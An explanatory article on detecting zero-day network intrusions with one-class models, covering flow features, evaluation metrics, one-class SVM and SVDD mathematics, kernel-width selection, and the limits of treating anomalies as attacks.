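# One-class detection of zero-day network attacks, and why fixed boundaries fail as traffic changes

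## Zero-day attacks and detectors trained only on normal traffic

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a network or a single computer and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Most of these systems depend on knowledge of earlier attacks, which people supply as written rules or as labelled examples for a machine-learning model. They can therefore miss a zero-day attack, loosely an attack that nobody has seen before. One-class detection instead trains a model only on normal traffic and flags whatever does not resemble it. This requires no examples of attacks, and a working network produces plenty of normal traffic. But normal traffic changes, so a model trained on one month's traffic may wrongly flag the next month's as an intrusion.

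### Packets, flows and features

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry a header (addresses, port numbers, protocol) and usually a payload, the content. A detector can inspect each packet, but a busy link carries a great many and encryption often hides the payload. Many machine-learning detectors therefore work on flows, which are summaries of network conversations. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, 2013), an internet standard, defines a flow as the packets that pass one point in the network within some interval and share certain properties. Traditionally those properties are the source and destination addresses and ports, and the transport protocol. This groups only one direction of a conversation, and many tools then join the two directions in a single record.

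The record reduces the conversation to a row of numbers, called features. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*, proposed a common list of 43 features so that researchers could test one detector on several datasets. The list includes the bytes and packets in each direction, the duration in milliseconds, the lengths of the longest and shortest packets, and the control flags that open and close a connection. None of these features depends on the payload, and most routers and switches can already export such records. In an invented example, loading a web page might become a flow of 1.4 seconds with 3 kilobytes out and 240 kilobytes in. The record leaves out the text of the page and any command that an attacker typed, so a detector that works on flows has to recognise an attack mainly by its timing and volume.

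Testing a detector also requires labeled traffic, but privacy and security concerns make it hard to get real traffic with reliable labels. Researchers usually build a test network instead, generate ordinary activity on it, run attacks, and label each flow by matching it against the attack log. The resulting mix of normal and attack traffic can be very different from that of a working network. Sarhan and colleagues counted 477 normal flows out of 3,668,522 in the original BoT-IoT dataset. In UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, 87% of flows are normal.

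### Signatures, labelled attacks and models of normal traffic

The oldest way to find an attack is to compare each event with a list of signatures, which are patterns that analysts have tied to known threats, such as a particular string of bytes. This works well for attacks on the list. A supervised classifier instead learns a rule from flows labeled "normal" or "attack", and may also detect variants of the attacks in its training data. A one-class detector trains only on normal flows. It gives each new flow an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the flow is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common type, the one-class SVM, fits a boundary around most of the training data.

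Slowhttptest, a denial-of-service tool, opens many connections to a web server and sends each request so slowly that the server runs out of connections for real visitors. A signature for Hulk, a tool that floods a server with rapid requests, would not match this traffic. A classifier trained on Hulk may also miss it. Xu and Liu (2025) found this in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, using CICIDS2017, a dataset of about 2.8 million flows from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. They trained two neural networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a convolutional network (CNN), on normal traffic and eleven types of attack. They left three attacks out of the training data: Slowhttptest, a similar tool called slowloris, and Bot, the traffic of infected machines under remote control. They trained a one-class SVM on normal traffic alone. The table gives the share of flows that each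 model flagged.

| Traffic | Among the classifiers' training examples? | MLP | CNN | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulk | yes | 99.2% | 99.8% | 68.9% |
| Port scan | yes | 99.95% | 97.1% | 1.0% |
| Slowhttptest | no | 3.5% | 8.4% | 94.8% |
| slowloris | no | 36.8% | 36.8% | 57.3% |
| Bot | no | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Normal traffic | yes | 0.3% | 1.8% | 6.8% |

A classifier is trained to separate normal traffic from the attacks it has examples of. This training doesn't determine how it will label flows unlike either, and Slowhttptest's slow trickle of data has little in common with floods and scans. The one-class SVM is trained only on normal traffic, so the lack of an example doesn't put it at a disadvantage. Slowhttptest is a favorable case, though. The same detector missed nearly all the Bot flows and 99% of the port scans, which both classifiers detected easily, and it flagged about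 one in fifteen normal flows as attacks.

Classifiers can sometimes detect attacks that were absent from their training data. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) found that most attack classes held out of training posed no significant risk. Those with low detection rates had features distributed quite differently from those of the other attacks. *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Lotfi and Lotfi, 2025) compared five supervised models on attacks that appeared only at testing, and chose XGBoost for its speed and high accuracy.

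In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) ran a stricter test on a corrected version of the same Canadian dataset. After removing duplicate flows, Zaro retrained four classifiers with each of six attack families left out in turn. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on about 1% of normal flows, all four caught at least 99.9% of familiar attacks. Average detection of the omitted family fell to 76.2% for a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), 40.2% for XGBoost, and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks. Taken together, these results most likely mean that a classifier catches a new attack when the attack resembles one from its training data.

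### The two senses of "zero-day"

In security practice, a zero-day is a flaw in software. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the annual review by Google Threat Intelligence Group, defines it as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their operations, had one in 2025. Attackers were exploiting it by August 9, weeks before the patch, and the victims' executives began to receive extortion emails in late September.

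The group counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These counts include only zero-days that were detected and disclosed. In 2025, 43 of the 90 affected business software and equipment, and about half of those 43 were in security and networking products. Charrier and colleagues note that the monitoring software companies install on ordinary computers cannot cover most routers and similar devices at the edge of a network. This is one reason to look for intrusions in network traffic.

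*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports more recent figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026). Zero-day exploitation rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Attackers exploited 141 flaws of all kinds between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth comes from flaws that already had a patch, and that attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and quickly turn them into working attacks. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Google also announced, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the first zero-day exploit that it believes an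 attacker developed with AI.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "zero-day" to mean a type of attack that was left out of the detector's training data and then used to test it, whether or not a patch exists. Slowhttptest counts as a zero-day attack in this sense if it is left out of training, even though it is a public tool. *ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) divides the attack types among a series of training stages and treats those from stages the model has not yet reached as zero-day. Nearly all experiments on one-class intrusion detection use some version of this definition, since labelled traffic from real zero-days is scarce.

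A good score on held-out attack types is evidence of how well a detector handles unfamiliar traffic, but weaker evidence of how well it catches exploits for unpatched flaws. Such an exploit may arrive in a web request whose flow record looks ordinary, and an old, well-documented tool can produce traffic that is new to the model.

Some researchers create synthetic "new" attacks by altering known ones. Zaro originally planned to do this, with the held-out attack families as a sanity check, but the check failed. Even under the strongest realistic alterations, the four classifiers detected between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks, far above their scores on families excluded from their training. A slightly altered attack stays close to the original, so it is a poor substitute for a new one.

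### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 flows, of which 100 belong to attacks. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 (true alarms) | 20 (missed attacks) | 100 |
| Normal | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
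- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal flows that it flags: 198 / 9,900 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are true: 80 / (80 + 198) = 28.8%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 42.3%. It is high only when both are high.

The detector's accuracy, the share of all flows it classifies correctly, is 97.8%. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%, so accuracy is a poor measure of detectors when attacks are rare.

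Recall alone is just as easy to misread, because a detector can raise it by flagging more traffic. In one test in *Jev-IDS* (2026), a random forest trained on very few labelled examples caught every novel attack, but only 59.8% of its alarms were correct.

Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test set. Xu and Liu also tested their one-class SVM on equal numbers of normal flows and unfamiliar attacks, and it reached 65.0% recall and 90.7% precision. If only one flow in a hundred were an attack, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 9%.

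A classifier can have a high average F1 and still miss every attack of a new type. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), classifiers trained without two attack families detected none of the 159 flows from those families. Their average F1 still exceeded 97%, because it was weighted by class size and 99.9% of the test flows were normal.

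Unlike these measures, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random attack gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal event, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. Not needing a threshold makes AUC convenient for comparing detectors, but it can badly mislead an operator. If one normal flow in ten scores higher than every attack and the other nine score lower, the AUC is 90%. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of normal flows has to set the threshold within that top tenth, above every attack, so the detector catches no attacks.

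The two detectors that Zaro trained only on normal traffic had a similar result. One was an isolation forest, which scores a flow by how few random splits separate it from the rest. The other was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal flows and rebuilds unusual ones badly. Their AUCs were between 88% and 90%, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one caught 10.5% of attacks and the other 4.6%. Both rates were lower than those of the four classifiers on attack families missing from their training data. The 94.8% for Slowhttptest is much higher, but it comes from a different model tested on a single favourable attack, and that model flagged nearly seven times as many normal flows.

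Those false-alarm rates also depend on later normal traffic resembling the training data. When Zaro set the thresholds of three classifiers on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic from the same five days of recording, a target false-alarm rate of 1% became 1.4% to 1.6%. Fuhrman and colleagues trained four one-class detectors once and then changed the normal traffic in stages, and all four performed worse. An evaluation of any such detector therefore needs to cover both what its boundary can catch at a false-alarm rate its operators can accept and what happens to that boundary when normal traffic changes.

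## How a one-class SVM draws a boundary round normal traffic

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) adapted the support vector machine (SVM) to work with a single class in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. A standard SVM separates two labelled classes with the flat surface that leaves the widest gap between them. A one-class SVM has only one class to train on, here normal traffic, so it maps the data into a space where separating them from the origin makes sense, and separates them there.

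### Separating the data from the origin

Each flow is a list of numbers, x. The method assigns it a vector φ(x) in another space, called feature space, which can have infinitely many dimensions. No computer could store such a vector, but the calculation needs only the inner products between pairs of vectors. For vectors of equal length, an inner product is largest when the two point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. A kernel function K(x, y) gives these inner products directly from the original numbers. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

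K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two flows' features and γ is a positive setting. K equals 1 for identical flows and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, so it measures how similar the flows are.

Because K(x, x) = 1, every φ(x) has length 1, so the vectors for all flows lie on a sphere centred on the origin. Yang, Kpotufe and Feamster (2021), in *An Efficient One-Class SVM for Anomaly Detection in the Internet of Things*, use this fact to explain why training on one class is enough. If normal flows resemble one another, their vectors form a patch on the sphere, and a hyperplane can separate that patch from the rest. An attack's vector also lies on the sphere, but if the attack resembles none of the training flows, its vector is almost at right angles to theirs and is therefore on the origin's side of the hyperplane.

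The plane consists of all vectors v with ⟨w, v⟩ = ρ, where w sets its direction and ρ its offset. Its distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. The larger this distance, the smaller the piece of the sphere beyond the plane, and the tighter the region that counts as normal. For n training flows, the best plane is the solution of this problem, known as the primal:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

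The first two terms push the plane away from the origin. The slack ξᵢ measures how far training flow i falls short of the plane, and the last term penalizes this slack. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the penalty. A small ν makes the penalty large, so the plane leaves few training flows outside.

Solvers usually work on an equivalent problem, the dual. It comes from attaching a multiplier αᵢ to each flow's constraint and setting the derivatives to zero. This gives w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), weights αᵢ that sum to 1, and an upper limit of 1/(νn) on each weight. Substituting these back leaves a problem in the weights alone:

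minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1

The double sum is the squared length of w, and w is a weighted average of the training vectors. The dual therefore finds the weighted average that lies closest to the origin. Weight on a flow that resembles many others makes w longer, so the solution shifts weight towards flows at the edge of the data. Once the weights are known, the decision function is

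f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) − ρ

The sum is the new flow's weighted similarity to the training flows. The detector accepts the flow if f(x) is zero or more and raises an alarm otherwise, so −f(x) can serve as the anomaly score, with a threshold of 0.

A training flow's weight also shows where it lies:

- Flows with weight 0 lie inside the boundary or on it, and removing them would not change the solution.
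- Flows with a weight between 0 and 1/(νn) lie exactly on the boundary, so the similarity score of any one of them gives ρ.
- Flows with the full weight 1/(νn) lie outside the boundary or on it.

Flows with a positive weight are the support vectors, and the detector has to store only these.

### A worked example with two points

For two training points on a line, at 0 and 1, with γ = 1 and ν = 1/2, each weight can be at most 1/(½ × 2) = 1. The similarity between the points is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, so the dual problem is to minimise ½(α₁² + α₂² + 2 × 0.368 × α₁α₂) with α₁ + α₂ = 1. This expression is symmetric in the two weights, and its minimum is at α₁ = α₂ = 1/2.

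Both weights are strictly between 0 and the limit, so both points lie on the boundary. The offset is the similarity score at either of them: ρ = (1 + e⁻¹)/2 = 0.684. Now consider two new points:

- At 0.5, the score is (e^(−0.25) + e^(−0.25))/2 = 0.779. This is above 0.684, so the detector accepts the point.
- At 2, the score is (e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹)/2 = 0.193, and the detector raises an alarm.

The score has a single peak at 0.5 and falls on both sides, so the accepted region is the interval from 0 to 1.

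A larger γ narrows the kernel, so similarity falls off faster with distance. At γ = 10 the weights are still 1/2 each, the offset is about 0.5, and the score at the point 0.5 is only 0.082. The accepted region has shrunk to two intervals beside the training points, each less than 0.0001 wide. A detector fitted this closely to its training data would flag almost every new normal flow.

By contrast, a small γ can make the boundary too loose. In this example, the midpoint between 0 and 1 stays inside the boundary until γ reaches about 2.4. That is reasonable if 0 and 1 are samples from one continuous range of normal behaviour. If they represent two separate activities, such as short web requests and nightly backups, traffic in the gap between them is not normal, and the detector would miss an attack there.

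The distances also depend on the units of each feature. A difference of 1,000 bytes between two raw flow records adds 1,000,000 to the squared distance, while a difference of one second in duration adds 1. Practitioners therefore rescale the features first, commonly by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training traffic.

### What ν guarantees

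Schölkopf and colleagues proved three facts about ν, together called the ν-property. They hold for any solution in which ρ is not zero.

1. At most a share ν of the training points lie strictly outside the boundary.
2. At least a share ν of the training points are support vectors.
3. Suppose that the training points are independent draws from one fixed distribution that gives no single value a positive probability, and that the kernel is analytic (a smoothness condition) and not constant. Then, with probability 1, both shares approach ν as the number of points grows.

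The first two follow from the limit on the weights. Every point outside the boundary has the full weight 1/(νn), and the weights sum to 1, so at most νn points can lie outside. No weight exceeds 1/(νn), so at least νn support vectors are needed to reach a sum of 1. In the worked example, neither point lies outside and both are support vectors, which fits the limits of one half. With a million training flows and ν = 0.01, at most 10,000 flows lie outside and at least 10,000 are support vectors.

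The third fact assumes that no single value has a positive probability and that flows are independent, and real traffic meets neither condition. Packet counts are whole numbers and many flow records are exact duplicates, so some values have a positive probability. The share of training flows outside the boundary can then stay below ν however much data there is. Flows are dependent because one visit to a web page can open dozens of similar connections within a second.

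The first fact describes the training flows, but an operator cares about the false-alarm rate on new ones. In *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees*, Suk and Kpotufe (2025) identify a result in the 2001 paper as the only earlier guarantee they know of that covers new data at a finite sample size. It applies to a slightly loosened threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it limits the false-alarm rate to about ν/r + 1/(r²n), where r is the largest distance from the origin at which a plane still has all the data beyond it. With a Gaussian kernel, r is at most 1, so this limit is looser than ν itself. Suk and Kpotufe's own variant adds ρ²/2 to the quantity to minimise. They proved that its false-alarm rate is below ν, given enough data and a similarly loosened threshold.

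These guarantees, too, assume that new normal flows come from the same distribution as the training flows. If normal values in the worked example moved from between 0 and 1 to around 2, the detector would flag all of them, whatever the value of ν.

### The smallest enclosing sphere

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclosed the data in a sphere instead of cutting it off with a plane. Their method, SVDD for short, looks for a centre a and a radius R:

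minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Slack variables again let some training points fall outside the sphere, with a penalty weighted by C. Tax and Duin also showed how to tighten the sphere with negative examples, so an operator can use records of a few known attacks.

The dual of this problem, as Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017), in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, write it, is to maximise

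Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

with weights between 0 and C that sum to 1. With a Gaussian kernel, K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is always 1, so the first sum is always 1 as well. What remains is to minimise the double sum, exactly as in the one-class SVM. Setting C = 1/(νn) makes the limits on the weights equal too, and the two methods then have the same solution. The squared distance of a new point from the centre is 1 − 2Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) + ‖a‖², which rises as the similarity score falls, so they also accept the same points.

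In the worked example, the sphere has a squared radius of 0.316. The point 0.5 is inside the sphere, at a squared distance of 0.126 from the centre, and the point 2 is outside it, at a squared distance of 1.298.

The agreement between the one-class SVM and SVDD depends on K(x, x) being the same for every x. The linear kernel, which is the ordinary inner product of the features, lacks this property. If the training points are 1 and 2 on a line and none may fall outside the boundary, a linear one-class SVM puts its boundary at 1 and accepts everything above it, including 1,000, while SVDD accepts only the interval from 1 to 2. Most work on network traffic uses the Gaussian kernel, which does have the property, so results for one method usually carry over to the other. Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues (2018) rely on this in *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector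 Data Description* to offer one rule for choosing the kernel width in both methods.

### Other detectors trained on normal traffic

*Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (Hussein and Anwar, 2025) groups novelty detectors by how they describe normal data. Some estimate its density, some measure distances to neighbours, some try to reconstruct each example, and some, like the one-class SVM, fit a boundary around it. The table compares those that appear most often in intrusion detection research.

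| Detector | What its score measures | Where its threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | Weighted similarity to the support vectors | Training computes ρ; ν limits the share of training flows outside |
| SVDD | Distance from the centre of the sphere | Training computes R; C has the role of ν |
| Isolation forest | Average number of random splits needed to separate the flow from the others | The operator picks a cutoff or the share of training flows to flag |
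| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density around the flow's nearest neighbours, divided by the density around the flow | The operator picks a cutoff above 1, the value for an ordinary flow |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Distance between the flow and its projection onto the main directions of variation | A high percentile of normal scores, or a formula that assumes a bell-shaped distribution |
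| Autoencoder | Difference between the flow and the network's reconstruction of it | Usually a high percentile of the errors on normal flows |

Training a one-class SVM or SVDD thus sets a threshold, while the other methods produce a ranking for which someone has to choose a cutoff. This difference matters less in practice because an operator can also discard ρ and choose a new cutoff for the one-class SVM's scores.

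Differences in what the score measures have larger effects. A Gaussian kernel has the same width everywhere, so a one-class SVM applies a single scale of distance to all traffic. Suppose a server's automatic status checks are almost identical, while its users' browsing varies widely. With a width that suits the browsing, the SVM may accept a clear departure from the status checks. LOF compares each flow with its own neighbourhood, so it can flag a small departure from the status checks and still tolerate a larger one in the browsing. PCA finds only straight-line relationships between features, and it can be hard to set up. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which its false-alarm rate depended heavily on how many directions of variation counted as normal. An autoencoder can learn curved relationships, but Hussein and Anwar note that it usually needs a large training set and careful tuning.

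Direct comparisons have ranked the one-class SVM differently. Xu and Liu preferred it to LOF. In their tests on the Canadian dataset, LOF wrongly flagged 75,430 of 454,620 normal flows, about 17%, while the one-class SVM flagged about 7%. *Flow-Based Detection and Identification of Zero-Day IoT Cameras* (2025) trained four detectors on traffic from devices other than cameras and tested whether they flagged hidden cameras. The one-class SVM was the least effective. Deep SVDD, which uses a neural network to learn the mapping into feature space instead of taking it from a fixed kernel, was the best. Isolation forest came second, though it performed poorly on several cameras. Each experiment used its own traffic, features and settings, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

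### Choosing ν and γ without attack examples

The usual way to choose a setting is cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that does best on labelled data held out of training. *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2017) points out that this fails when there are no abnormal examples. Held-out normal flows can be used to measure false alarms but not missed attacks, and the easiest way to avoid false alarms is to draw the boundary so loosely that it accepts nearly everything.

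The ν-property gives a starting point for choosing ν. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of normal flows might try ν = 0.01. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), a large benchmark comparison, used 0.03 throughout. But traffic that an operator believes to be normal may include an undetected infection, and ν must also be large enough for the boundary to exclude it. This can require a different value from the one suggested by the tolerable false-alarm rate.

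An operator can train with one value of ν and then set the threshold separately, using the scores of normal flows. Yang and colleagues describe doing this for their own detectors, allowing 5% false alarms by setting the threshold so that 5% of normal flows score as more unusual. Flows held out of training are better for this, because the boundary is already fitted to the training flows.

γ has no comparable interpretation, and researchers have proposed many rules for choosing it. The simplest use the distances between training flows. Yang and colleagues set γ = 1/h², where h is the 25th percentile of all the pairwise distances. Two flows a distance h apart then have a similarity of e⁻¹, or 0.37.

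The 2017 paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues starts from the fault at the other extreme. As the kernel gets narrower, each flow's similarity to every other flow approaches 0, and in the limit every training flow becomes a support vector. Their "mean criterion" chooses a width just large enough to keep the table of similarities a set distance away from that state. With N training points and γ = 1/(2s²), the formula is

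s² = D² / ln((N − 1)/δ²)

where D² is the average squared distance between two training points and δ is a constant, for which they recommend √2 × 10⁻⁶. D² depends only on the variance of each feature, so a computer can find it in one pass over the data.

The two rules can give very different boundaries. With a million training flows, the mean criterion assigns a similarity of about 1.4 in a billion to two flows separated by the average squared distance. Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested a rule closely similar to Yang and colleagues', setting h to the median distance. This median rule did poorly on all five of their two-dimensional test shapes, while the mean criterion traced most of them well.

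*Peak Criterion for Choosing Gaussian Kernel Bandwidth in Support Vector Data Description* (2016) proposes a slower rule. The rule starts with a very narrow kernel and widens it step by step, solving the SVDD problem each time. It stops where the second derivative of the dual's optimal value with respect to the width first reaches zero. On a dataset with four clusters, this rule separated all four, while the mean criterion merged two. But solving the problem so many times takes a lot of computation on large datasets.

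Yang and colleagues tested how well their simple distance rule sets the kernel width of a one-class SVM for network flows. They trained SVMs on 5,000 flows at a time, described by packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and compared the rule with choosing the width with the help of 75 labelled examples of the novel traffic.

| Traffic treated as normal | Traffic to detect | AUC, width chosen with labels | AUC, distance rule |
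|---|---|---|---|
| A personal computer | A denial-of-service attack | 62% | 59% |
| An infected device in a botnet | An infected device mining bitcoin | 65% | 59% |
| A computer in the MAWI dataset | A different computer | 99% | 99% |
| A computer in the MACCDC dataset | A different computer | 86% | 81% |
| An idle smart fridge | Someone using the fridge | 93% | 93% |
| An idle Amazon Echo | Someone using the Echo | 91% | 85% |
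| An idle dishwasher | Someone using it, or a washing machine | 71% | 68% |

The rule never lowered results by more than six percentage points, so a lack of labels was not the main difficulty. Results varied far more with the traffic. Only the first row compares an attack with ordinary traffic, and the detector did little better than guessing in that case, even with labels.

A poorly chosen kernel width can also make a detector worse than guessing. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble*, ran a one-class SVM with its software's default settings on 27 datasets from outside networking. One dataset contained images of handwritten digits, with one digit treated as abnormal and the rest as normal. The AUC was 21.6%, so the detector usually rated the abnormal digit as more normal than the others. When they scored each image only by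 its similarity to the nearest of 1,000 selected training images, the AUC rose to 90.9%. The default settings probably did badly because they made the kernel too wide. A wide kernel treats even distant images as similar, so adding up the similarities gives the highest scores to images in the middle of the data, even if no training image is close by. Normal traffic is also a mixture of many activities, so a network detector can have the same problem.

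### The cost of training and scoring

The dual problem uses the similarity of every pair of training flows. For a million flows, that is a table of a trillion numbers, or 8 terabytes at the usual 8 bytes each. Common solvers avoid storing the whole table by adjusting a few weights at a time, but training time still grows faster than the number of flows, n. Hayashi and colleagues give training time as proportional to n³ for the standard method and n² for a faster variant, the least-squares one-class SVM. Training on ten times as many flows would therefore take a thousand times as long with the standard method and a hundred times as long with the variant.

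Scoring can be a bigger burden than training because the detector has to score every new flow. It compares each one with every support vector, and by the ν-property there are at least νn of them. With a million training flows and ν = 0.01, that means at least 10,000 comparisons per flow. Yang and colleagues found that the number of support vectors is often close to the number of training flows. Their models, trained on 5,000 flows, took about 13 milliseconds to score 100 flows on a server and 66 to 90 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer comparable to a home router. If the share of support vectors stayed the same, a model trained on a million flows would take 200 times as long, or 13 to 18 seconds per 100 flows on the Raspberry Pi.

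The simplest remedy is to train on a random sample, but the sample can miss rare kinds of normal traffic. If a monthly backup accounts for one flow in 100,000, a sample of 5,000 flows has about a 5% chance of including a backup flow, and the detector may flag the next backup as an attack.

Hayashi and colleagues removed the optimisation. Their simplest version gives every training point the same weight, as the one-class SVM does at ν = 1, where no weight can exceed 1/n. The score is then a standard estimate of how dense the data is around a point. On most of the 27 datasets its AUC was close to the one-class SVM's, so much of what the optimisation adds is a threshold and a shorter list of points to store. They also tried to shorten the list without optimising, by keeping only the points least similar to the average of the data, but this was less reliable. On another dataset of handwritten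 digits, with the larger class as normal, keeping 200 points and adding up the similarities cut the AUC from 78.6% to 45.6%.

Yang and colleagues kept the kernel but compressed its feature space. They described each flow by its similarity to 100 randomly chosen training flows, reduced these 100 numbers to 5, and fitted a mixture of at most 20 bell-shaped clusters to the result. A flow far from every cluster raises an alarm. With labelled examples to set the width, these detectors scored flows 9 to 23 times as fast as the one-class SVM and used about a twentieth of the space. They were also much better at detecting the denial-of-service attack, with AUCs of roughly 87% to 97% against the one-class SVM's 62%. Yang and colleagues think the compression helped by discarding unhelpful detail.

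But the compressed detectors were more sensitive to the choice of width. Under the distance rule, their AUC on the MAWI traffic fell to between 13% and 16%, while the one-class SVM's stayed at 99%. An operator without labelled examples would not have seen this drop, because AUC cannot be computed from normal traffic alone.

Suk and Kpotufe use another approximation, random Fourier features. This method draws d random vectors ω from a Gaussian distribution whose spread depends on γ, and replaces each flow x with a list of 2d numbers, the sines and cosines of the products ω·x. After rescaling, the inner product of the lists for flows x and y is the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over the d draws, which approaches the Gaussian kernel as d grows. The plane's vector w then has 2d numbers, so scoring a flow takes the same time whether the detector trained on a thousand flows or a billion. The detector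 can also train on each flow once and then discard it, which makes it practical to keep adjusting the boundary as new traffic arrives.

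## When "unlike normal traffic" does and does not mean "attack"

An alarm from a one-class detector means only that a flow has little in common with the normal flows in the training data. Concluding that the flow belongs to an attack takes four further premises:

1. The operator can collect a sample of normal traffic that contains no attacks and covers every kind of normal activity.
2. The chosen features place normal traffic in a region that a boundary can enclose.
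3. Attacks fall outside that region.
4. Few normal events fall outside it.

All four can hold for one network and kind of attack but fail for another. Some ordinary events weaken each of them.

### Four hard cases

In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, hoping the server will run them. Suppose an ordinary product search sends 600 bytes and receives 20 kilobytes, while a malicious one sends 640 bytes and receives 21 kilobytes. The flow record leaves out the payload, which contains the malicious text. If the attack's record matches that of a normal search, a detector that uses only flow records must treat both the same way, wherever it draws its boundary.

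An operator could add features from the request text, such as the share of punctuation marks, but encryption often hides that text. Adding features also makes an unusual value in any one of them count for less. When each feature is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the average squared distance between two normal flows is 2 per feature, or 86 for 43 features. An attack that lies 5 standard deviations from the average in one feature and is ordinary in the other 42 has an average squared distance of 110 from normal flows, only 28% more. With only two features, the same attack would have an average squared distance of 28, seven times the normal average of 4.

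An intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password goes through the same exchange with the server as the employee would. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) quotes an early proposal by James Anderson for catching such "masqueraders" by looking for use at odd hours and for an unusual frequency, volume or pattern of access to data. These features describe a user's habits, so they could expose an intruder who copies the whole customer database at 3 a.m. But they would miss one who reads a few documents during office hours, and they would flag an employee who works late before a deadline.

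A rare backup job can cause a false alarm even if the training data include earlier runs of it. Suppose ten of a million training flows come from a monthly backup, and ν = 0.01. Each flow's weight is at most 1/(0.01 × 1,000,000) = 0.0001, and no similarity exceeds 1, so the ten flows together add at most 0.001 to the next backup's score. If nothing else in the training data resembles a backup and the offset ρ is above 0.001, the detector flags the new backup.

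The same limit on the weights gives some protection against attacks hidden in the training data, because a handful of attack flows would also fall outside the boundary. It does not help against a persistent infection, such as a computer that contacts its controller once a minute and so produces 43,200 flows in a 30-day month. If those are among the million training flows, the boundary can exclude at most 10,000 of them, so the detector accepts at least 33,200 as normal.

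A surge of customers when a sale opens can look like a denial-of-service attack. Connections multiply, the server slows down and each flow lasts longer. A feature that counts connections per second would help detect a flood of malicious requests, but it would also put the surge outside the boundary. Without that feature, individual customer flows and malicious requests may both look normal.

### Sommer and Paxson's objections

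Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few operators used machine-learning anomaly detectors after years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples of normal traffic alone, and it can treat everything else as hostile only if those examples cover all normal behaviour.

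They also pointed out that the volume of normal traffic, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change a great deal within hours, even on one network. Mistakes are also more serious in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A poor book recommendation does a shop little harm, but an analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and one missed intrusion can do serious damage.

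Another objection from Sommer and Paxson is what they called the semantic gap, the difference between reporting something unusual and telling an operator what it means. Peer-to-peer file sharing, for example, might be routine at a university but a breach of policy at a bank. The traffic could be identical at both, so deciding whether it is allowed requires information from outside the traffic data.

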